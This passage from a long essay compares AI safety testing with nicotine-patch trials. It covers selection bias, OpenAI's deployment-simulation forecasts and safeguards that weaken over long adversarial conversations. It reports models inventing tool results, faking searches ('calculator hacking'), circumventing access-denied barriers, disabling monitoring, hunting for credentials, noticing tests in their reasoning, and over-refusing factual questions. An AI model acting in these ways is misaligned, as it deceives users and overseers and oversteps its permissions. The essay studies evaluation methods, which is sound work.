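When a developer picks the version with the best test result, that result will on average make the version look better than it is, even if all the versions are equally good. For example, if five versions each misbehave on 1% of prompts and the developer tests each one on 1,000 prompts, the lowest of the five results will average about 0.65% by chance. The developer can avoid this bias by testing the chosen version again on new prompts and reporting only that result.

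Retesting causes trouble when the developer stops as soon as it gets a result it likes. In Kaur's calculations, a model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of passing 520 prompts without a failure. If the developer makes changes that don't help and runs the test up to three times, the chance of at least one clean run rises to 93%. If it instead trains the model on the prompts that failed, the next result may be clean because the model has learned those prompts. Developers should fix the failures they find, but they then need new prompts to test whether the fix works more widely.

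Finally, the developer decides what goes in the report. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared how 186 reports that developers published at release and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders, covered seven subjects, including bias, privacy and harmful content. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it was declining for bias and environmental impact. In interviews, developers said such disclosures got low priority unless they helped win customers or meet a legal requirement. The sample left out joint evaluations with bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute because these dealt with other subjects, such as biological weapons. Developers may therefore report more on the risks that worry governments most.

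### Developers' results compared with outsiders'

Nobody seems to have repeated Etter, Burri and Stapleton's NRT study for AI safety evaluations. Such a study would need many results for the same behaviour in the same models, from both developers and independent testers, and these are scarce. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of nearly 50,000 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party. A funnel plot wouldn't help much either, because it needs many trials of roughly the same treatment, and a developer typically publishes one result for each test.

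In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. This doesn't show how biased developers are, because Reuel, Chim and colleagues do not report whether developers' scores were usually the more flattering ones, and their threshold makes no allowance for chance. Outside organisations can disagree with each other just as much. For one model listed as Llama 3.2, Hugging Face reported 20.9% on a general knowledge and reasoning test, while Arcadia Impact, another outside organisation, reported 61.8%. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in set-up, and some may come from mistakes in matching the records, because the software that matched benchmark names was right in only 77% of a sample.

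Developers documented their tests less well than outsiders did. In 180 cases where both had reported a result, the outsiders supplied on average 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers supplied none. But results that came only from the developer were rare for public safety benchmarks, at 0.8%, compared with 15.1% for benchmarks of models acting as agents. That is reassuring about public tests, but it doesn't cover private ones. For instance, outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test unless the company shares the prompts.

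*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites earlier research by Mai and Liang, which found that outside scores for ability were often substantially lower than developers' own. Developers' comparisons with rival models may also be unreliable. *The novelty exposed* (2026) found that, of 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights, 22 copied at least some rival models' scores from other reports and only eight included any third-party evaluation.

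In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a test that put 60 forbidden questions to each model in about 20 disguised forms. An automated grader gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly worse scores than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's researchers read the answers and concluded that the grader's mistakes accounted for most of the difference. The grader tended to recognise blunt refusals but miss subtler ones, and it made more mistakes on the Claude models. In one case, a landlord wanted to hide discrimination against families and disabled people. Claude Opus 4 answered with lawful criteria for choosing tenants, and the grader marked this as a failure.

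A developer can also run a test that is unfair to its own models. Another of OpenAI's tests replayed attacks that people had discovered while trying to break OpenAI's models. The Claude models did slightly better than o3, as OpenAI had expected, because nobody had designed the attacks for Claude. In a third test, on factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more things up. Which company's models look better on that test depends on how many useful answers it takes to make up for a wrong one.

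When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, they found weaknesses in the tests that each company might have missed alone. Anthropic's tests also covered subjects, such as whistleblowing, that OpenAI's did not. But OpenAI warned against treating the results as an exact comparison, partly because it knew its own models far better than Anthropic's. A single exchange between two rivals is also too little evidence to establish whether developers are generally too lenient when they test their own models.

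Independent results are not a neutral standard either. A researcher who catches a model lying has a more interesting paper than one who finds nothing. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reviews 19 studies, chosen partly for their influence, and acknowledges that striking demonstrations of danger were probably over-represented because null results attract less attention. Etter, Burri and Stapleton found no asymmetry among the nicotine trials without industry support, so those trials made a reasonable benchmark. In AI, developers' results could be too reassuring and outsiders' too alarming, in which case the difference between them would exaggerate the developers' bias.

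### What developers can test that outsiders cannot

Taking testing away from developers altogether would be a mistake. They know how to get the most out of their own models, and they can fix a failure on the day they find it. They also hold the real conversations needed for deployment simulation and can't share them freely. Despite their criticism, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues note that only developers can report with authority on some matters, such as where their training data came from.

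Timing is another advantage. Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some of the worst risks, because a model may do harm inside the company once staff start using it. A test of the final model also can't show whether the company monitors all its uses of the model or responds properly to a warning. Apollo proposes giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo does this kind of work and would benefit from the change, but that doesn't affect whether its point about timing is right.

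### Registration, forecasts and outside evaluators

Medicine's main remedy for unpublished trials is registration. Before a trial starts, its sponsor enters it in a public database, along with details such as the planned number of participants and the main outcome, so that others can notice if the results never appear or the outcome changes. Etter, Burri and Stapleton expected registration to reduce publication bias, but it became compulsory in many countries only after most of the trials in their 2007 analysis had taken place.

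An AI developer could register a safety evaluation in the same way. The entry would name the model version, the prompts, the grader, the number of attempts, and the result that would delay the release. To keep the prompts secret, the developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, which would later prove that nobody had changed it. This rarely happens now. Reuel, Chim and colleagues' database had a field for a link to a preregistration, and it was empty for all 635 benchmarks. Developers run too many informal tests during training to register them all, but it would be enough to register the tests that decide whether a model is released, as long as somebody checks for missing results.

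Before releasing a model, developers can also record a forecast of how often it will misbehave in ordinary use, as OpenAI has done for some behaviours. The forecast can turn out too low or too high, so a developer can't make it accurate just by predicting little misbehaviour. The forecast also gives outsiders a specific claim to check later. But the same company usually makes the forecast and measures the outcome, so an outsider would still need to check some of the conversations and the grading.

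Interest in outside evaluators grew quickly in 2026. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking all leading developers to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. The evaluators would keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the developer, and receive no payment that depended on their findings. The letter also asks companies to use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements, which would make it harder for a developer to rely on one friendly evaluator.

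These conditions would still allow a developer to pay its evaluator and to choose a different one next time. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) compares this risk to the one in credit ratings before 2008, when bond issuers paid for the ratings. Its simulation assumes that developers that pay an evaluator learn much of how a hidden test is scored, and can submit several versions and keep the best. The simulation can therefore illustrate how payment might inflate scores, but not how often it does.

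Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed setting up an industry body to test advanced models before release. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who suggested a body like the one that polices American stockbrokers. If the body collected fees from every developer and assigned the evaluators itself, an evaluator that reported bad results would be less likely to lose its next contract. But the developers would found and fund the body, so they would also need to give up control over whom it hires and what it publishes.

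## Trial participants, test prompts and the people and conversations they stand for

The trials in *Nicotine replacement therapy versus control for smoking cessation* enrolled people who wanted to quit and who typically smoked at least 15 cigarettes a day. In 1999, nearly 60% of smokers in California smoked fewer than 15. AI developers also test on unrepresentative samples, and many of their prompts are far more likely to cause trouble than the ones most people send.

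### Light smokers and reluctant ones

Pierce and Gilpin estimate that light smokers accounted for 37% of the increase in the use of cessation drugs among Californian quitters from 1996 to 1999, although medical advice at the time did not recommend the drugs for them. The state's smokers were also becoming less like the trial participants, as moderate to heavy daily smokers fell from 56% of all smokers in 1990 to 41% in 1999.

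Suppose NRT adds five percentage points to the quit rate of heavier smokers, the kind of people who took part in the trials, and nothing to that of light smokers. The average gain is five points if all users are heavier smokers but three points if 40% are light smokers, even though NRT works equally well for heavier smokers in both cases.

This calculation requires the share of light smokers among NRT users, which is smaller than among all smokers. In 1999, only 4% of quitters who had smoked fewer than five cigarettes a day used a drug, compared with 12% of those who had smoked five to nine and 35% of those who had smoked 25 or more.

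The calculation also depends on the benefit for light smokers, which the trials hardly measured. The example uses a benefit of zero, taken from the California survey, but the true figure could be higher if self-selection biased that survey.

Pierce and Gilpin suggest that volunteers may be unusually motivated because they are willing to put up with the demands of a trial. Researchers can ask customers how many cigarettes they smoke, but motivation is harder to deal with because they have no equally good measure of it. The Canadian researchers who mailed out patches got closer to ordinary smokers by phoning random households, but they still enrolled only people who said they would use the patches.

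### From a test result to a real-world rate

The same arithmetic applies to AI. A model's misbehaviour rate in use is its failure rate in each kind of situation, weighted by how common that situation is:

real-world rate = sum of (share of real use × failure rate) over all kinds of situation

Suppose half the prompts in a test are hard and half are ordinary, while only 1% of real prompts are hard.

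| Kind of prompt | Failure rate | Share of the test | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 50% | 99% |
| Overall failure rate | | 5.05% | about 0.2% |

The test overstates the danger by a factor of about 25, although it measured both failure rates correctly. A developer that knows how common each kind of prompt is in real use can correct the result by reweighting it.

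The error can reverse if the test leaves out a kind of situation. Suppose a fifth of real use is long coding tasks, which the test left out, and the model oversteps its instructions in 30% of them. The real-world rate is then about 6.2%, higher than the test result. Reweighting makes the forecast worse here, because it lowers the estimate to 0.2%. It can't account for a failure rate that nobody has measured, and the trials' lack of light smokers causes the same problem.

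Reweighting also fails if the prompts within a category differ between the test and real use. If testers collected the most troublesome hard prompts they could find, the model may fail on 10% of those but only 2% of the hard prompts that users send. Similarly, a trial volunteer who smokes 20 cigarettes a day may differ from someone who smokes just as much and buys nicotine gum on impulse.

The test may also provide too little evidence about the situations that matter most after reweighting. In the example, ordinary prompts cause about half of all failures in real use but only 1% of failures in the test. If the test has 1,000 prompts, 500 of them are ordinary, and the model has a 61% chance of passing all 500. If it does, the reweighted estimate of its failure rate is 0.1%. With one failure the estimate is 0.3%, and with two it is 0.5%. A developer that wants to know the real-world rate therefore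 needs many more ordinary prompts, even though the model will pass most of them.

Finally, the shares can change, so a forecast based on last month's users may be wrong if a new feature attracts different people or gives existing users something new to do.

### Tests built from hard prompts

Testers choose hard prompts because ordinary ones rarely produce a failure. But readers can easily mistake the results for real-world rates, and for harassment by GPT-5.4 they would overestimate the rate by a factor of about 330. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on such prompts do not represent average traffic. It gives similar warnings about other tests, including one that measures factual accuracy using conversations in which users had reported a mistake by an earlier model.

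Choosing prompts because an earlier model failed on them can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 1% of prompts, but never on the same ones. In a test made up of the old model's failures, the old model always fails and the new one never does, although neither is safer. Real models share many failures, so the distortion is usually smaller, but it still favours the newer model. OpenAI acknowledges this effect for a set of attacks that it designed to break its earlier models. As expected, those models did worse on the attacks than GPT-6 Astra.

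The improvement from one model to the next may also look larger in a hard test than in ordinary work. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model doing office tasks runs into a barrier such as an "access denied" message. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 19%. When OpenAI replayed its staff's real coding tasks with both models, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour, and minor flags fell only from 19.5% to 13.6% of tasks. The test and the replay cover different behaviours, so this isn't a clean comparison, but a developer shouldn't assume that a two-thirds reduction in a hard test will be equally large in use.

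*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* includes an attempt to estimate real-world rates of disallowed content from results on hard prompts. For each kind of content, the researchers plotted three earlier models' test rates against their rates in use, on logarithmic scales. They fitted a straight line to the three points and used it to forecast GPT-5.4's rate in use.

The forecast for harassment was reasonable, at 47.6 per 100,000 responses against an actual rate of 63.4. The forecast for help with non-violent crime was 0.7, about a sixteenth of the actual rate of 11.4. GPT-5.4 had not failed on any of the hard prompts in that category, so the line predicted almost no failures in use. The line was also drawn through only three points, which is very little evidence.

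### Replaying real conversations

With deployment simulation, testers don't need to define and weight categories of prompts, because a random sample of real conversations already contains each kind of situation in roughly the right proportion, including kinds no tester has thought of. The method has five steps.

1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model and cut each one off after a user's message.
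2. The new model writes the next response, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
4. The researchers add any important new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions, and measure how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, they apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

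The new model writes only one response per conversation. The user's earlier messages were replies to the old model, and nobody can know how that user would have replied to the new one. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

OpenAI's researchers applied the method to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All were with the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate, self-harm or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concern dishonest or unhelpful conduct, such as inventing search results or claiming to have finished work that the model has not done.

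Like a drug trial, the simulation has exclusion criteria. The ChatGPT sample left out temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and conversations from users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also left out ChatGPT Enterprise customers, programmers who connect to the models directly, and people using the coding agent Codex. The forecasts therefore apply to ordinary ChatGPT conversations without attachments, and may be wrong for a company that has connected the same model to its customer records.

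### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers first checked whether the simulation could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common. For 13 large changes, the simulation predicted the right direction 12 times (92%), compared with seven times (54%) for Challenging Prompts. Including behaviours that Challenging Prompts don't cover, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

The two methods gave different answers in only five of the 13 cases, and the simulation was right in all five. Three of the five concerned extremism, where the hard prompts gave no direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the hard prompts in seven. The simulation still looks better, but there is much less evidence for this than the percentages suggest.

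The researchers also compared forecast rates with actual rates for all 20 categories and three releases. The correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91, where 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a straight line. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the study, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, that error would give a forecast of 15 or about 6.7.

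A much simpler forecast, which reuses GPT-5.2's old rates, does about as well as the simulation at predicting GPT-5.4's rates. It works because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and those differences tend to persist from one model to the next. The simulated rates in the published table have a correlation of about 0.88 with GPT-5.4's actual rates, compared with about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates, and both forecasts have a median error of about 1.5-fold.

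The researchers tested this comparison formally. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed number of failures, and compared the simulation with the assumption that nothing would change. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It did well on some large changes and badly on others, as these figures per 100,000 responses show:

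| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning treats as false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
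| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows why the method could be valuable. Dishonesty about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. A developer relying on the old rate would have missed it. The last row, on calculator hacking, shows why nobody should rely on the simulation alone. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

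The study puts some emphasis on categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where the simulation was more accurate than the old rates in eight of 11 cases. This comparison favours the simulation, because the old rates in those categories must be wrong by at least that factor. In the nine categories that changed less, the simulation was more accurate only three times. Before release, the developer doesn't know which categories will change. It could use the simulation to predict them, but then it would also have to act on false alarms.

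The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. Those forecasts were not significantly better than either the old rates (p = 0.64) or the estimates from hard prompts (p = 0.13). After the release, the researchers made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before any of them looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts were significantly better than the hard-prompt estimates (p = 0.006). The researchers then found a mistake in their calculation of the hard-prompt estimates, and correcting it reduced the advantage (p = 0.047). They say the corrected result should not count as confirmation, because they had already seen the outcomes when they made the correction.

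There is suggestive evidence that the method forecasts rates better than hard prompts do, but only weak evidence that it does better than assuming no change. It did better at finding a new behaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers later audited a simulation of that release and found the behaviour, so their list would have included it before users encountered it. This is only one success, with a fairly common behaviour, and it is the behaviour whose frequency the simulation later got most wrong.

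### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the old conversations differ from the new ones, or because the model behaves differently in the simulation than in the real product. The researchers separated these two sources of error with three comparisons:

- They had GPT-5.4 respond to openings from its own real conversations and compared the result with its actual rates. The conversations come from the same release, so any difference beyond chance comes from the simulated environment.
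- They compared GPT-5.4's simulated responses to GPT-5.2's conversations with its simulated responses to its own. Both sets come from the same environment, so this isolates the effect of using older conversations.
- They compared the simulation based on GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.4's actual rates. This gives the full error of a forecast made before release.

The two errors can cancel. If the environment halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast will match the actual rate. An accurate forecast therefore doesn't prove that the simulation is good, and the researchers need the separate comparisons to detect each error.

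The simulated environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated responses differently from the live product, and they have since changed it. Calculator hacking depends on a browser tool, so a poor imitation of the product could affect it.

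This result is encouraging for someone choosing test prompts, because conversations with GPT-5.2 represented those with GPT-5.4 fairly well, and most of the large errors had another cause. But both sets came from ChatGPT, a few months apart, and the researchers warn that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. NRT went through a similar change when it moved from prescription to over-the-counter sale. A forecast based on patients who got patches from their doctors would have left out the customers who had never asked a doctor for help.

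Even without a new product, conversations and behaviour vary over time. Misbehaviour rates typically varied more from week to week with the same model in use than they did between one model and the next. Some of this variation may reflect changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions. The researchers had sampled from long periods to cover a wide range of uses, but now think the most recent conversations would probably have given better forecasts.

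### Models that use tools

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task, such as editing files or running programs. One task may involve hundreds of tool calls, and each result can depend on files or websites that have since changed. The developer also can't just let the new model act on live systems, because it might delete or leak something, which is the kind of harm the test is supposed to predict.

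OpenAI's researchers had another language model imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, using GPT-5.4's records to simulate GPT-5.5. The imitating model had four kinds of help:

- the original record, so that it could return the same result if the new model made the same call, including errors such as a lost connection;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands safely;
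- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results;
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything.

To check the realism, the researchers showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. Without the extra help, the judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is strong evidence that the simulation had no flaw obvious to that judge, but a small flaw could still affect a rare behaviour. The original record also becomes less useful when the new model takes a very different approach to the task.

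OpenAI has used the method for later releases. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that the simulation predicted serious misbehaviour would be more common in coding tasks than with GPT-5.5, and that monitoring of staff use found an increase of similar size. Misbehaviour counts as serious if a reasonable user would probably not expect it and would strongly object to it, such as deleting cloud data without permission or switching off a monitoring system. However, some of the replayed tasks came from staff using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes the test less demanding than a forecast based only on the older model's conversations.

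OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for GPT-6 Astra (0.063% of tasks) and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. However, flags for searching for credentials, such as passwords or access keys, became more frequent. The simulated continuation passed as real in 42.6% of comparisons, so this judge could tell the difference more often than chance. References to a possible test were also more common in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning than in the reasoning in the original records, which makes its good result somewhat less reassuring.

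OpenAI can avoid some of the problems it had with absolute rates by replaying the same tasks with both models. If the simulated environment hides half of each model's misbehaviour, the ratio between the models is still correct. The ratio will be wrong if the environment affects one model more than the other, for example because only the new model tends to use a tool that the simulation imitates badly.

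### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't run the full method, because ChatGPT conversations are private. They could use WildChat instead, a public collection of about a million conversations. These date from April 2023 to May 2024 and come from people who agreed to share their chats in exchange for free access to older ChatGPT models.

OpenAI's researchers replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would misbehave more often, where guessing would give 50%. Conversations two or three years old did surprisingly well, but 63.9% accuracy would be a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model.

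Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, looked more closely at where public chat data fails as a substitute. They added two older models, o3 and GPT-5, and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. Old conversations can also reveal new faults in a new model. Replaying WildChat produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use, even though the models in the original conversations did not have this problem.

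For six behaviours connected with tools and long tasks, such as falsely promising to keep working in the background, the forecast errors were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. About two-thirds of the WildChat sample consists of conversations with no more than two messages from the user, and in 3% the user only says hello. More conversations of this kind would not help much, because they leave out the situations in which an agent goes wrong. This is the same problem as with light smokers, except that the group missing here is likely to become more important as people give models longer tasks.

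Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. They acknowledge that a judge might favour its own company's models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so that check can't rule out a shared preference for OpenAI's models. A comparison with Petri, a tool from OpenAI's rival Anthropic that generates conversations to draw out serious misconduct, provides better evidence. For the 11 models that appeared in both rankings, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order.

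This agreement may mean that ordinary conversations contain useful evidence about serious risks. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults, such as a model inventing facts or agreeing to things it should refuse, in which case neither ranking is much evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right. If the second is, developers would still need tests aimed at the worst outcomes, even for a model that does well in both rankings.

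### OpenAI's part in the evidence

OpenAI developed the models and the simulation, chose the categories, and measured the outcomes with its own graders. It has at least as direct an interest in the result as a company running a trial of its own patches. A rate of misbehaviour per 100,000 ordinary responses also sounds more reassuring than a percentage of hard prompts, even if both figures are accurate.

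The study has some protection against that interest because the researchers registered their hypotheses and scoring rules, published the result that did not support their main hypothesis, and corrected two mistakes that had made their method look better than it was. But the forecast and the outcome share a grader, and if it misses the same deception before and after release, the two will match even though both are too low. Several of the graders rely on the model's written reasoning to recognise deception, so they would become less useful if future models revealed less of their intentions there.

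OpenAI's own follow-up has been incomplete. In the GPT-5.6 system card, it reported that a simulation of GPT-5.5 based on that model's own conversations had a median error of 1.5-fold. This checks the simulated environment but not a forecast, because the conversations took place after GPT-5.5's release. OpenAI had published forecasts for GPT-5.5 before the release, but it then changed the simulation too much to compare those forecasts fairly with the actual results. It said it would make such comparisons a priority for future releases.

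Another developer could repeat the study with its own users' conversations. The test would be fairer if the developer settled the whole procedure before release and kept a copy of the software, so that it could still check the original forecast after later improvements. It should also publish the old model's rates beside the forecast, since there is little reason to trust a simulation's prediction of a change if the old rates predict the new model's rates just as well.

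## Use that differs from the test

A common explanation for the weak results of over-the-counter NRT is that customers use too little of it, stop too soon and go without counselling. If that is right, the product works as well as the trials found, but only for people who use it as the trial participants did. AI models could also perform worse in ordinary use than in tests, because users have longer conversations with them than testers do, connect them to other software, and don't always give them the information they need or follow their advice.

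### How long customers used nicotine replacement

Pierce and Gilpin found that half of the Californians who used NRT in 1999 had stopped using it within 14 days, although the usual advice was to continue for at least six weeks. Only about 20% of people who took a drug to help them quit also had one-on-one or group counselling.

Cost may have been part of the reason. A six-week supply of patches cost about $150, nearly as much as smoking a pack a day for that long. Of the NRT users who paid for everything themselves, 22% used it for six weeks or longer, compared with 40% of those whose insurance paid in full. But fewer than 5% of users had full cover, so the 40% figure could be anywhere from 22% to 57%. Users with full cover may also have differed in other ways, such as being more likely to have talked to a doctor.

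The average length of use stayed at about four weeks from 1992 to 1999, which is evidence that shorter use was not the reason the long-term benefit disappeared. But the typical user may have stopped earlier in 1999 than in 1992 without much change in the average, because a minority of users in 1999 continued for much longer than the rest and raised the average to twice the median. The 1992 average is also uncertain, with an interval from 22 to 38 days.

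### People who relapse stop using the patch

People who use NRT for longer are almost certainly more likely to quit, but this is partly reverse causation, since people who start smoking again have little reason to keep wearing a patch. In California, 32% of NRT users went back to smoking and gave up NRT at the same time. Another 23% carried on with NRT after they relapsed, typically for three weeks. The other 45% were still off cigarettes after they stopped using NRT.

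Suppose 100 smokers buy patches, and 60 of them relapse within two weeks and throw the rest away. The other 40 use the patches for six weeks, and 15 of them are still not smoking six months later. The success rate is 38% among people who finished the course and zero among people who didn't. The rates would differ this way even if the last four weeks of patches had no effect. To find out whether a longer course helps, researchers have to assign its length at random.

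If short use alone explains the gap, and people benefit only when they use enough NRT, then by a rough calculation adequate use would have to be about 4% as common among customers as among trial participants. In the large English survey, 18% of people who used no aid had quit. With the Cochrane risk ratio of 1.55, NRT should add 9.9 percentage points to that, but the survey's odds ratio of 1.03 is equivalent to a gain of only 0.4 points. At the upper limit of the survey's interval, 1.15, the gain would be 2.2 points, and adequate use would have to be 22% as common.

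The higher figure is barely possible, since 22% of the Californians who paid for their own NRT used it for six weeks. But it would require that every trial participant finished the course and that shorter use had no benefit. The Canadian trial of mailed patches suggests otherwise, because the quit rate more than doubled even though only about a tenth of the people who received patches and answered at eight weeks had used them all.

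Similarly, lack of counselling can explain why fewer customers quit, but not why NRT users do no better than people who quit without help, because the relative effect of NRT hardly depended on support in the trials pooled in *Nicotine replacement therapy versus control for smoking cessation*. The main doubt about this reasoning is that even the trials with the least support may have provided more than a shop customer gets. Pierce and Gilpin note that in 1992, when NRT required a prescription, doctors and pharmacists may have advised people on how to use it.

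### Safeguards in long conversations

Many safety tests score a single reply to a single request. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges than in long ones, where parts of the model's safety training may degrade. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules after many more messages. OpenAI did not report how often this happened.

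Long conversations would contain more failures even if the safeguards never weakened. If a model has a 1% chance of failing in each reply, about 39% of conversations with 50 replies will include at least one failure. To show that safeguards weaken, researchers need to show that the failure rate per reply rises as a conversation goes on.

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured this with three fairly small models that anyone can download. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the same harmful goal, either specialised medical advice or help building a weapon. A separate classifier labelled every reply safe or unsafe. The researchers ran 2,500 conversations of 51 replies for each model and goal. In shorter tests, they also followed every branch of a conversation as far as the sixth reply. The table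 gives the share of safe replies.

| Model | Medical: 1st reply | 6th | 51st | Weapon: 1st reply | 6th | 51st |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90% | 46% | 28% | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 43% | 22% | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 85% | 38% | 15% | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline came within the first six replies. Later, the classifier tended to rate the simulated user's messages as less harmful, while the model's replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis suggest that a model's earlier concessions, which remain in the conversation, make further ones more likely. However, a follow-up that looks innocent, such as a request for more detail, can still serve the harmful goal. Nobody checked the classifier's labels by hand, and few real users would ask for the same forbidden thing 50 times. The study is good evidence that the first reply is a poor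 guide to later ones, but not of how often a model would fail in ordinary use.

The result can change in far fewer than 50 replies. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested 4,000 conversations of three replies each, in which the user intended to treat themselves. The share of replies with unsafe medical guidance rose from 26% to 63% at the second reply, then fell to 53% at the third. Of the conversations that began with a safe reply, 61% later included an unsafe one. Length alone can't explain this pattern, because the results also depended heavily on the type of follow-up. After a safe first reply, follow-ups that involved comparison with other people led to unsafe guidance 80% of the time, compared with 22% for those about pharmacies or getting hold of a drug.

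Those conversations were written or generated for a test. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used real WildChat conversations to check whether models flatter users, hide that they are AI or encourage emotional dependence. The best model, Grok-4.7, broke at least one rule in 32% of replies to opening messages and in 39% of conversations with two to five user messages. Part of that increase comes from longer conversations having more replies to check. The researchers also picked conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was fine and a later one wasn't, so the sample favours late failures.

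The models' rankings were broadly similar in the two settings, but Claude Opus 4.7 fell from fifth on opening messages to 11th on longer conversations, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from sixth to 14th. A company that chose a model based on first replies could therefore pick the wrong one.

Developers could look for the same effect in their logs, but they would face a version of the patch problem. A person who wants something forbidden may keep arguing after a refusal, while someone with a harmless question leaves once they have the answer. Long conversations would then contain more failures because of who was having them. The reverse is also possible, since a person who gets the forbidden answer at once has no reason to continue. A fairer test puts the same request at the end of conversations of different lengths. Deployment simulation includes long conversations if they are in the sample, but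 comparing them with short ones raises the same problem.

OpenAI has since worked on these failures. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the company's latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations about self-harm and suicide, chosen because they were likely to cause failures. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) then reported a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations on the same subject, but didn't give the rates before and after. If this means that safe responses became 50% more common, the earlier rate was at most two-thirds. The second test was presumably much harder than the first, so the 95% figure applies to one set of conversations, not to long conversations in general.

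The 2026 update also deals with warning signs that are spread over several conversations. ChatGPT can now use short notes on earlier safety concerns when someone starts a new chat. A test that starts every conversation with no history would miss both these warning signs and the effect of the notes.

### Tools and surrounding software

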